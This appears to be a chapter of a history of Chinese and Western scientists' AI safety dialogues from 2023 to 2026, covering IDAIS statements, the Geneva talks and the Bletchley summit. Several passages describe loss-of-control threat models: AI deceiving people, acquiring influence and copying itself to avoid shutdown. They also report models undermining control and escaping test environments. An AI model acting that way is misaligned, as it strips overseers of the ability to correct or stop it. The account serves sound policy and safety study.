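Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke by video. He said that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher" (Li, *OpenAI CEO*) and that China should play a key part in setting safety guidelines. According to Concordia, he also wanted Chinese researchers to contribute to technical work on alignment. This was unusual for an American executive to say while Washington was restricting China's access to advanced chips. He risked little by saying it, because he was asking for research, not offering to share any technology.

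Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google the month before to speak freely about the dangers of AI, explained why he now expected superintelligence sooner than before and discussed how hard it would be for people to keep control of it.

Yao appeared with Stuart Russell four months before they convened the Ditchley meeting together. They discussed how an AI system could take account of everyone's interests, and how countries could agree to cooperate before a race to build AGI began. *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (Wallstreetcn, 2023), which uses Yao's Chinese name, reports that Russell's most pressing concern was the apparently unrestrained competition among technology companies. Russell also held that ChatGPT and GPT-4 do not really answer questions, because they do not understand the world. Like Zeng, he warned of catastrophe but had a low opinion of the models then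 on sale.

Huang spoke about the difficulty of controlling something more intelligent than its makers. He argued that people knew too little about how to build safe AI to close the discussion. He was more cautious than in his hopeful 2015 article.

BAAI also invited Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who did not share the worries of some other speakers and firmly opposed the March letter. According to PingWest's summary of his talk, he said that current systems take a roughly fixed number of computing steps between input and output, and so cannot reason and plan as people and some animals do. Anyone who accepted this had less reason to fear that scaling up the same systems would soon lead to loss of control.

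Senior Chinese scientists had now publicly, in Beijing, discussed loss of control with the foreign researchers they would later sign texts with, though the speakers did not issue a joint statement. Sheehan counts the forum and the public remarks of Huang, Zhang Ya-Qin and Yao in these months among the signs that ChatGPT had made the subject less marginal in China.

### Zeng Yi and the ambassador at the Security Council

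On 18 July the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI. Britain, which held the Council's presidency that month and was already planning its own summit, called the meeting. Of the two Chinese speakers, Zeng was an invited expert and Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, represented the government.

Zhang Jun called safety "the bottom line that must be upheld". He wanted governments to set up ways to detect AI risks early and respond to them, to test systems more thoroughly, and to keep humans in control, so that "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". He also worried that terrorists might misuse AI. The rest of his speech was more familiar. He wanted the United Nations to lead, and accused a "certain developed country", obviously the United States, of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others.

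Zeng went much further, telling the Council that AI carried "a risk of causing human extinction". He argued that people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that finding a solution might take decades. On present-day AI, he repeated that generative AI has no real understanding, and said that AI should never pretend to be human. He proposed a Security Council working group on the near-term and long-term challenges of AI, and wanted humans to keep the final decision on the use of nuclear weapons.

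Concordia AI took the ambassador's words as a sign that the Chinese government was aware of and concerned about extreme risks. It may have been, but a stop button is also useful on an automated weapon or a faulty power grid. MOST's expert committee had already asked in 2021 for people to be able to shut down an AI system at any time. Zhang Jun did not mention superintelligence or extinction in the passages Concordia reports. Zeng could evidently say more than his government did, at least when he did not contradict it.

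On 26 October, six days before the Bletchley summit, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named the members of a new High-level Advisory Body on AI, which was to advise on how the world should govern the technology. Its almost 40 members served in a personal capacity, not as delegates. The Chinese members included Zeng, who lists the post in his author's note to *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (Zeng, 2024), and Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing. The appointments suited China's preference for discussing AI at the United Nations.

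### The closed talks in Geneva

In January 2024 the Financial Times revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had secretly met Chinese AI experts twice in Geneva, in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly on conflicts in the Middle East, convened the meetings. The Chinese side included people from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions.

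According to the newspaper, the participants discussed possible technical cooperation and more concrete policy proposals, some of which informed the Security Council meeting and the preparations for Bletchley. An anonymous participant said that American, British and Chinese officials had known about the talks. But no official seems to have negotiated there, so the talks were probably track 2.

ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, so the Chinese participants came mostly from institutions that study frontier models or advise the state, while the Western participants worked for companies that were building them. If the two sides had agreed on a safety test, the Western companies could have started using it immediately, but the Chinese experts would first have had to persuade others to adopt it.

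Neither the names of the Chinese participants nor any agreed text is public. Without the names, it is impossible to tell whether the scientists who went to Ditchley in October had already talked to the Western laboratories in Geneva. The claim that the talks influenced the Security Council and Bletchley meetings comes from people involved in the talks, and nobody has identified a sentence in either meeting's record that originated in Geneva. There were other channels, and Concordia AI counted eight track 1.5 or track 2 dialogues on AI between 2022 and May 2024.

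### "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress"

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, came out in the last week of October and was the most detailed joint text of the period. It set out the dangers they expected from advanced AI and what companies and governments should do about them. Four of the 24 authors were Chinese: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and the political scientist Gao Qiqi. Sheehan places the paper shortly before the Ditchley meeting, but Tsinghua AIR dates that meeting to 18–20 October, so the paper appeared a few days after it.

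Much of the paper is about loss of control. Companies are trying to build general systems that can act by themselves and pursue goals, and nobody yet knows how to ensure those goals are the ones people want. A criminal might give a system a harmful goal, or the system might acquire one by accident in training. It could then learn to deceive people, win their trust, obtain money and influence decision-makers. It could also copy itself to other computers, as worms already do, so that its operators could no longer switch it off.

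The paper also describes a way of losing control that needs no deception. When AI does a job faster and more cheaply than people, companies and armies that insist on human checks may fall behind those that drop them. They may therefore choose to hand over more and more decisions, until taking them back is no longer practical. The paper warns that an irreversible loss of control could lead to large-scale loss of life and "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity".

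This argument is clearer than the one Gao Wen, Huang and their colleagues made in 2021, which linked the danger to a machine with an autonomous consciousness. In the 2023 paper, a system needs only a badly chosen goal and enough ability to pursue it to be dangerous, so doubting that machines will ever be conscious is no reason to dismiss the argument. It does depend on a forecast that systems will learn to plan well, because those that cannot will not deceive anyone for long. LeCun's talk in Beijing had been about that limitation.

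The authors asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted governments to require developers to register frontier models and test them for dangerous capabilities. In China the CAC already kept a registry of algorithms, though for other purposes, so registration would have been less new there than in the West. VentureBeat thought the proposals significant because the summit at Bletchley was a week away.

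A target of one third is hard to check because companies seldom publish what they spend on safety, and much of the work is difficult to classify. Training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it less likely to give harmful answers but also makes it a better product. Sixth Tone mentions smaller proposals in the Chinese discussion, one for a fifth of researchers and another for a tenth of capital. China had made no major state investment in safety research, so it would have had to change its spending a great deal to meet any of these targets.

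In 2019 MOST's governance committee, which Xue chaired and Gao Qiqi belonged to, had asked only for research into the risks of "more advanced" AI. Xue was now warning in English of human extinction, a week before a MOST vice minister spoke at Bletchley. Xue had signed the paper as a professor, and it did not commit the ministry to anything. But ministry officials could ask Xue, as their adviser, what Western scientists meant by frontier risk.

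A revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), appeared in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024, the day before the next AI summit opened in Seoul. In October 2023 the authors had called their text a short consensus paper and proposed "urgent priorities". In *Science* they offered what they called a comprehensive plan, which drew on the experience of other safety-critical technologies. They acknowledged "promising first steps" by governments, but still thought the response far too small for the progress many experts expected.

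All four Chinese authors kept their names on the *Science* version. The University of Oxford (2024) introduced Yao in its announcement as China's first Turing Award winner. The public policy school at Tsinghua, a state university, then published a full Chinese translation on its website, listing the Tsinghua authors and their positions.

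## The Ditchley Park meeting of October 2023

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park from 18 to 20 October 2023. More than 20 scientists and governance specialists came from China, North America and Europe. *Managing AI Risks* came out shortly afterwards, with Bengio as first author and Yao and Zhang among its Chinese co-authors.

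FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, organised and facilitated the event, according to its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Its partners were the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research group, and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts private discussions of public affairs. Two of the four conveners were Chinese, but the organisers listed no Chinese institution as a partner.

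One stated purpose of the meeting was to inform talks between governments. CHAI published the participants' joint statement in English and Chinese on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened.

### The 19 signatories

CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories, four of whom worked at Chinese institutions: Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin at Tsinghua, Zeng Yi at CAS and Zhang Hongjiang at BAAI. (CHAI calls Zhang Hongjiang the chairman of BAAI, while Tsinghua AIR calls him an adviser.) Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin had already signed the May statement on extinction. Yao probably had not, so this may be the first joint warning of its kind he signed.

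The other 15 included computer scientists, such as Dawn Song of Berkeley, and people close to government. Sana Khareghani had headed the British government's Office for AI, and Karine Perset, whom CHAI lists without an affiliation, worked on AI policy at the OECD.

Tsinghua AIR writes that only some of the participants at Ditchley signed the statement, so at least two people must have declined or been unable to sign. CHAI's press release attributes the statement to "attendees" and does not mention that some did not sign. Nobody has published their names or reasons. An official or company employee might have needed permission, and a scientist might have found the warning too strong. The statement is therefore evidence of what its 19 signatories thought, but not that the whole meeting agreed.

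### What the statement claims

The signatories begin with misuse. They write that frontier systems already produce convincing misinformation and may soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and that people can easily get round developers' safety filters. They then warn of "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". *Managing AI Risks* explains at some length how this would happen, but the signatories do not.

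They add that even aligned systems, which do what their designers intend, could destabilise or disempower existing institutions. The Chinese version is milder here, using "weaken" instead of "disempower" and "social mechanisms" (社会机制) instead of "institutions", so a reader is less likely to think of governments.

Considering these dangers together, the signatories conclude that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity "in the coming decades". An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or would permanently ruin its prospects. The Chinese term, *shengcunxing fengxian* (生存性风险), literally means a risk to survival, so it lacks the ambiguity of *anquan*. Unlike the May statement, this one gives a time frame, though a loose one, and it does not estimate a probability.

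Most of the rest of the statement is about what governments should require. The signatories want developers, sellers and users to register any model above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and models derived from it. They do not say where the threshold should be or how to measure capability. This is a practical problem because a regulator who wants to register a model's creation has to act before anyone can test its capabilities.

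*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers of such meetings, describes a common way around this. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, generally close together. A government that knows who owns these clusters can check whether an owner is training a model without permission. The Ditchley signatories also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, probably for the same reason. Neither the guide nor the Ditchley statement solves the problem of open-source copies, which anyone can keep on a private computer.

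The signatories also call for independent third-party audits of frontier model developers. The auditors would examine information security as well as model safety, since a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predict how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. Presumably a regulator could then compare the predictions with the results, and would trust a developer less if its predictions were often wrong.

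The statement's strictest proposal concerns "red lines", which it does not define. If a system crosses one, its operators must immediately shut down the system and every copy of it, and governments should cooperate to make sure that this remains possible. During training and before release, developers of the most advanced models should also show regulators that their systems will not cross these lines. Russell told the press that developers who could not show this "cannot build or deploy their systems".

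On this point the Chinese version is stricter than the English. In English, developers "should demonstrate" this "to regulators' satisfaction", while in Chinese they "must" prove it to obtain the regulator's approval (批准), which sounds more like a licence. There is no sign that anyone intended the difference. Chinese companies are used to asking for official approval, so the translator may have chosen a familiar phrase.

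Finally, the signatories ask leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. *Managing AI Risks* sets almost the same target but also counts work on "ethical use" towards it, so the Ditchley target for companies is harder to reach.

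### Chinese rules that resembled the proposals

Several of the statement's proposals resembled existing Chinese regulation, which it does not mention. The CAC's algorithm registry was already compulsory, but only for services that could sway public opinion, whereas the Ditchley proposal would cover any sufficiently capable model. The signatories wrote that governments' ability to see emerging risks was "currently missing", so the four Chinese signatories evidently did not think the CAC's registry provided it.

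The ethics review rules of October 2023 come closest to the idea of checking a system early, because they require an outside review of some highly autonomous systems before development begins. But each institution's own committee does most of the reviewing, whereas the Ditchley signatories wanted regulators to decide.

China had also endorsed the ability to switch systems off, in the Ethical Norms of 2021 and in its ambassador's "stop button" speech at the Security Council, but neither set red lines that would make a shutdown compulsory. The phrase "stop button" still appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of quotations compiled by MIRI, an American research institute that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous.

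None of the Chinese rules described so far resembled the spending target or the monitoring of data centres. The overlap on registration, review and shutdown probably made the statement easier for Chinese professors to sign, since there they were asking for stronger versions of measures their government had already adopted or endorsed.

### Mistakes in accounts of the meeting

Some press coverage gave the spending target as 30 per cent instead of one third. It also reported that the scientists wanted an international regulatory body, which went further than their written call for an "international coordination process" and a global network of institutions for safety research and governance.

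The same coverage described the Chinese signatories as academics attending the Bletchley summit. Neither CHAI nor Tsinghua AIR says this, and signing at Ditchley did not include an invitation to Bletchley. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which reprints a later IDAIS statement, mistakenly places the first dialogue at Bletchley Park. The two events are easy to confuse because both took place in English country houses within two weeks of each other.

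Some accounts place *Managing AI Risks* before the meeting, probably because they date the meeting by its statement, which CHAI released after the paper came out.

### How a scientists' dialogue is supposed to work

Guest, Aird and Heide published their guide on 31 October, the same day as the Ditchley statement. Fynn Heide signed the statement and was its press contact, so the guide is not an independent standard for judging the meeting. He later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. The three writers also admit that they had little experience of such dialogues. They relied on handbooks about track 2 talks, their own judgement and three earlier cases, one of them a series of AI ethics workshops that brought together researchers from East and West.

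They learned most from the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began discussing nuclear weapons in 1957. Historians credit the conferences with contributing to treaties on nuclear tests and missile defence. The last case is the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. The US National Institutes of Health adopted its recommendations, but only 12 of its 139 participants came from countries not allied with the United States.

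In Guest and colleagues' account, scientists from rival countries meet as private individuals to try to understand a technical problem together, then try to persuade the institutions they work for or advise. Guest and colleagues expect much of a dialogue's influence to come from these private conversations. A public statement can help in another way. American officials may put off a safety measure because they think China would not take a similar one, and Chinese officials may think the same of America. A text signed by experts from both countries makes this belief harder to hold.

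Organisers should choose people who follow the meeting's rules, are willing to go beyond official positions and have good contacts in the institutions they hope to influence. Guest and colleagues prefer mostly technical participants, because technical questions more often have clear answers. Ditchley did well by these criteria. About three-quarters of the signatories were scientists or engineers, and Yao had a better reputation with the Chinese leadership than almost any other computer scientist. No well-known sceptic signed, though there may be sceptics among the participants who left their names off. If none attended, the meeting did little to test the arguments for existential risk.

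To build trust, the guide recommends shared meals, excursions and the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. It also advises organisers to make clear how little influence some participants have. Otherwise, a foreign colleague might feel deceived if a Tsinghua professor signs a call for compulsory audits and the Chinese government then does nothing.

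A facilitator can also point out misunderstandings. Guest and colleagues cite an example from Peter Jones, who has run many track 2 talks. Two groups each thought that their own side's politics were messy and the other side's were orderly, so each expected the other to move first. The talks progressed once Jones pointed this out. There is no detailed public account of the Ditchley discussions, so it is unknown whether anything similar happened there.

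The venue fit poorly with the advice of Guest and colleagues, who recommend neutral ground such as Singapore or Switzerland. Britain is an American ally, and the Ditchley Foundation describes its mission as "the renewal of democratic societies, states and alliances". They also warn that Chinese participants may feel outnumbered if organisers invite experts from many countries, since most countries with leading AI researchers are American allies. Only four of the 19 signatories worked at Chinese institutions. This evidently did not put off Yao and Zhang, and the organisers held the second meeting in Beijing.

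The guide recommends naming the participants who benefit from being named, keeping the others confidential, and being open about this approach. The organisers roughly followed this advice, but CHAI did not say openly that it was taking this approach.

Guest and colleagues list three ways a dialogue can do harm. One is that it may convince people that AI will be very powerful without convincing them that it is dangerous, so that they go home wanting to build it first. Guest and colleagues say they have seen this reaction repeatedly among people in policy and research, and they therefore advise against spending much time on military uses. The Ditchley statement does not mention armed forces, whereas Fu Ying's talks with Brookings were mainly about weapons.

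Participants may also lose influence at home if others think they are helping a rival or conducting foreign policy without permission. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because one of its main funders, Cyrus Eaton, seemed too friendly to communism. President Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash for fear of political attacks. CHAI's press release does not list the Ditchley meeting's funders.

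The remaining danger is that researchers will reveal how to build more capable systems. The authors think a dialogue adds little to this risk, because researchers who want to share such knowledge can already publish it. The risk was especially small at Ditchley, since none of the signatories worked for a large AI company. But this also meant that none of them could change the policy of a company such as OpenAI or Baidu from inside. Zhang Hongjiang came closest, because his institute, BAAI, trains large models.

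### Beijing and Venice, 2024

The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with a much broader group of Chinese signatories. They included Huang Tiejun of BAAI, Xue Lan, and Fu Ying, one of the main Chinese participants in the talks on military AI. Zhang Peng, the head of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, were among the signatories from companies.

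The scientists defined the red lines that the Ditchley statement had not. They said nobody should develop systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks. On the second day they presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers said the officials were enthusiastic, but no official has confirmed this publicly.

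*Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), by the London think tank Chatham House, cites the Beijing meeting as proof that scientists can keep talking while their governments compete. It argues that scientists are more comfortable than politicians admitting uncertainty, which makes their discussions less political. But it adds that policymakers can use or reframe supposedly independent expertise for their own ends, and that such exchanges matter only if their findings inform policy.

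The third dialogue was in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. Its main theme was AI safety as a "global public good". Economists use this term for something that benefits everyone, including those who do not contribute to it, so each country is tempted to let others provide it. The English text from Ditchley had already used the phrase, but the Chinese text had said only "common interest" (共同利益). The Chinese text from Venice used the economists' term.

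According to the organisers' press release, EIN Presswire's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), the participants wanted international agreements and institutions to prepare for AI emergencies, guarantees of safety from developers, and more research on verification. Verification means checking whether developers and states are telling the truth about the safety of their systems. Without it, a government that keeps to a red line cannot know whether its rival does too. The text in Noema also suggests that countries could close their markets to those who do not comply with global standards.

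The signatories in Venice included Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at Singapore's digital regulator. The headline of Al-Sibai's article, *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, exaggerates how soon they expected trouble. Al-Sibai quotes them as writing that systems as intelligent as humans are likely "in the coming decades", though many experts expect them imminently. She more fairly criticises the statement for being detailed on remedies but relatively vague about what the risks are and how they might come about.

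### Shanghai, 2025, and London, 2026

By the Shanghai meeting of 22 to 25 July 2025, the scientists thought they had evidence of behaviour they had previously only predicted. They wrote that some systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They wanted developers to test and monitor advanced models before and after release, and an international body to help reach agreement on verifiable red lines. They also called for research on systems that are safe by design, rather than made safe by safeguards added later.

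The Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, were partners in running the event, which took place alongside the World AI Conference. The *Special Edition* of Concordia AI's newsletter on the conference calls the statement the "Shanghai Consensus". The organisers say the group again met senior Chinese officials and company executives.

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that all four Ditchley conveners signed the resulting statement. The statement is mainly about misuse. The signatories predict that within a year, attackers with very few resources will have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have, and that biological misuse will follow. They mention loss of control only as one of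 the wider risks ahead.

Their main new demand is that governments and developers agree on levels of cyber capability at which developers must test a model before release and delay making it widely available, and that they set these levels in a "legal compact" rather than rely on voluntary commitments alone. The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The official Chinese translation is less careful than the one from Ditchley. It puts hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives at stake, while the English has trillions of dollars and millions of lives.

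The later statements also show how hard it is to enforce a red line. In Beijing the scientists had wanted to prohibit systems that deceive their creators or carry out cyberattacks. In Shanghai they reported deceptive behaviour in existing systems, and in London they wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. By the scientists' own account, developers had crossed at least one of these red lines or come very close to it. In the London statement, the scientists asked developers to check users' identities, give trusted defenders early access, and delay some releases, but did not ask anyone to shut these systems down.

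### What governments and companies have adopted

No government or company seems to have publicly named IDAIS as its reason for adopting a proposal. No large developer appears to have promised to spend a third of its research budget on safety, and governments have not agreed on a list of red lines or on a way to shut down every copy of a dangerous system.

Some official texts have moved in a similar direction. In July 2026 the chair of China's World AI Conference called for crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale", in a passage about terrorists and criminals who misuse AI (*Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, Jiemian, 2026). This resembles the Venice proposal on emergencies and the London warning about misuse, but the chair mentioned neither and wanted the United Nations to play the central role, as China had long preferred.

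China Daily reported in February 2026 that 17 Chinese companies had made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary of an international scientific report that Bengio chaired, notes that a small number of jurisdictions are starting to turn some risk management practices into law. These legal requirements are closer than the companies' commitments to the compulsory registration and audits that the Ditchley signatories had asked for. But many other people were asking for the same measures. Guest and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 98 per cent of 51 experts agreed that leading laboratories should commission outside audits. The survey apparently included only Western experts, and Guest and colleagues hoped that dialogues would show whether Chinese experts agreed, as four did at Ditchley.

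The dialogues have had a clearer effect on who works together. Russell, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin all contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chaired. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists all four conveners on the steering committee of a scientific exchange held in Singapore in May 2026. The committee also included Xue Lan, Brian Tse, Zhou Bowen and Chris Meserole, who had helped set up the Brookings talks with Fu Ying.

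In October 2026 Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and about 400 other scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They also wanted it to keep a registry of serious incidents, as *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports. Models had by then broken out of poorly secured test environments and into other organisations' computers. A month earlier six American companies had signed a voluntary accord on safety measures at the White House, with no formal means of enforcement.

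## China at the Bletchley Park summit

For most of the summer of 2023 it was unclear whether Britain would invite China to its AI Safety Summit. The British government first suggested that it would invite only "like-minded" countries, according to *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. On 30 August the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, visited Beijing and said that isolating China would be a mistake.

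A spying case then made the invitation harder to defend. Around 10 September, news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of working for Beijing. Both he and the Chinese government denied the allegation. According to HuffPost UK, police had made the arrest earlier in the year, but China Daily wrote as if it had come just before Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the Chinese premier in New Delhi on 10 September, and called the timing "probably no coincidence".

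When China Daily published its editorial on 17 September, it understood that Britain would admit China "in some capacity", perhaps on the sidelines. It blamed this on American objections, for which it gave no evidence. The newspaper wanted China to be a full participant and called it ludicrous for a Chinese delegation to wait for the decisions of "like-minded" countries. A state newspaper would hardly have asked for a larger role at a summit that Beijing meant to avoid, although an editorial is not a government statement.

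Two days later Cleverly confirmed the invitation but did not say whether it covered both days of the summit. The Chinese newspaper Global Times later mentioned reports that Britain had considered keeping Chinese delegates out of half the sessions for fear of spying.

### The argument over the invitation

Cleverly said Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". In a speech on 26 October, Sunak said there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. He admitted that inviting China might not have been easy.

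Much of the opposition to inviting China came from Rishi Sunak's own Conservative Party. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, told the Daily Mail that China was a threat and that "engaging with them only makes us look weak". Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him in October, urging him to withdraw the invitation. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023), an article in the telecoms trade press, quotes her as writing that Beijing saw AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security". She also reminded Sunak that in 2020 Oliver Dowden, by then his deputy, had ordered the removal of the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks.

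Sunak could have agreed with everything Truss wrote about Beijing and still invited China, because a dangerous Chinese model could harm people in Britain whatever its makers' politics. Her comparison with Huawei is also imperfect, because Britain removed Huawei's equipment to avoid depending on the company for its networks, and the summit gave China no access to British infrastructure. Her objection would be stronger if Britain had proposed sharing the results of security tests with Beijing, but it did not.

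Britain also had a more self-interested reason to want China at the summit. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit, pointed out that several leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies were likely to stay away. China's attendance would partly make up for their absence and help Britain claim a leading role in AI governance.

By then China had accepted the invitation, but Chatham House thought it was leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute. On 17 October the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China. Beijing had protested, but it still sent a delegation to the summit.

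### Who came from China

The UK government's official list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the Chinese government and, among 86 companies, universities and civil society groups, four Chinese organisations. CAS and Concordia AI are listed under academia and civil society, and Alibaba and Tencent under companies. Baidu, which made China's best-known rival to ChatGPT, is not on the list, although its chief executive had spoken publicly in May about preventing loss of control over AI.

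Three of the Chinese participants are known by name: Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who represented the government; Zeng Yi of CAS; and Brian Tse of Concordia. The participant list gives only organisations, so it does not show whom Alibaba and Tencent sent. Tse had advised or worked with three of the other organisations present, OpenAI, GovAI and the Partnership on AI.

Zeng was probably the only one of the four Chinese Ditchley signatories to attend. Neither Tsinghua, where Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin work, nor BAAI, where Zhang Hongjiang had a post, is on the list. The three could have come with the government's delegation, but there is no sign that they did. Press reports that described the Chinese signatories as academics attending the summit therefore seem to have been right only about Zeng. The list does include the home institutions of the two Western conveners,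 Stuart Russell's Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal.

Tsinghua's absence was surprising. Xue Lan chaired the expert committee of Wu's ministry and had just co-authored a paper on extreme AI risks, and Fu Ying had been ambassador in London. It is unknown whether Britain invited the university and its professors did not come, or Britain never invited it.

Concordia AI called all four organisations "non-governmental", but the label fits Concordia and the two companies better than CAS, which is a state academy. Zeng was an employee of the Chinese state when he attended the Bletchley summit, though he had already spoken about extinction in terms his government did not use.

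### Wu Zhaohui's speech

Wu is a computer scientist and was president of Zhejiang University before he joined MOST, so he probably knew more about the technology than most of the ministers present. The CAC, which wrote China's binding rules, does not appear in the published accounts of the delegation.

He spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had tightened the chip restrictions two weeks earlier, was on the same stage. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the Chinese delegation said AI governance affected the fate of all humanity. It wanted countries to manage the technology's risks more strictly and to give development and security equal importance. It also called for a larger say for developing countries and an international mechanism open to every country.

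Wu also promoted Xi Jinping's new Global AI Governance Initiative. Concordia AI and the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) both report that he called for AI to remain under human control. MOST's expert committee had made the same demand in 2021. Xinhua's English report omits Wu's call, and he does not mention superintelligence or extinction in any of the three accounts.

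Two of Wu's other points were more contentious. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports that he defended the open release of AI models, which lets anyone download and modify them, and said that "all nations have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology". Bill Drexel, an analyst at a Washington defence think tank, took the statement about rights as a reference to the chip restrictions. He thought Wu's remarks on open release pointed to another coming dispute, because China benefits from models that Western companies release, while some people in the West had begun to worry about misuse.

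China's Ministry of Science and Technology published the speech on its website the same day, so Chinese readers could see that a vice minister had gone to Britain to discuss AI safety with American officials and had conceded nothing on trade.

### Zeng Yi's roundtable

After the plenary the participants divided into groups for eight roundtables, first on four kinds of risk and then on what developers, governments and scientists should do. Zeng chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances in frontier AI capabilities. Three of the other chairs were ministers, and Zeng seems to have been the only AI researcher among the eight chairs. British officials already knew him from the Security Council meeting in July.

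The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains short summaries agreed with the chairs. Zeng's group noted that AI systems could already do far more than many people had predicted a few years before, and expected more surprises as investment grew. One reason is that developers can connect a model to other systems in so many combinations that nobody can foresee every result before release. The group therefore wanted developers to test new models rigorously and in secure conditions, and thought the hope of benefits did not justify rushing.

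The group also acknowledged that open release helps research and transparency. But nobody can take back a dangerous model once others have copied it, and the group thought this deserved "particular concern". Wu had defended open release from the platform a few hours earlier. The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, because the group also wanted an open discussion of the benefits and risks. The summary covers the whole group's discussion, so it is weak evidence of Zeng's own views, but he evidently did not use his role as chair to protect his government's position from challenge.

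Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the roundtable on loss of control. Her group agreed that current models posed no existential risk. It was unclear to them whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human oversight, but they found too little evidence to rule this out for future systems. They mentioned a pause in some kinds of development as a possible response. Zeng, who had signed a call for a pause in March, probably did not attend this roundtable, because the four sessions on risks seem to have run at the same time.

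The summaries do not list the other participants at each table. Xinhua reports only that the Chinese delegation joined discussions on AI safety and other issues, so there is no public record of what Tse, Alibaba and Tencent contributed that day.

### What the Declaration commits China to

On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. Journalists reported that China signed it. The published text lists the countries represented and has no signatures, but nobody has disputed that China agreed to it.

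The governments wrote that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI. They defined the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and some specialised systems that could do similar harm. The risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The governments were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. Their strongest warning was that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

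The Bletchley Declaration went beyond the other international texts on AI that China had accepted, such as the G20 principles and UNESCO's Recommendation. China agreed in it that a general-purpose model could cause a catastrophe without anyone intending it. The wording also leaves less room for the ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", because the governments named specific dangers. These do not include politically unwelcome speech, though a Chinese official could read "disinformation" broadly enough to cover it.

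The governments did not define "catastrophic" in the Declaration, estimate a probability or mention extinction. The Ditchley signatories had warned of an existential risk the day before. A government that expected nothing worse than a large cyberattack could accept the Declaration but could hardly have accepted the Ditchley statement.

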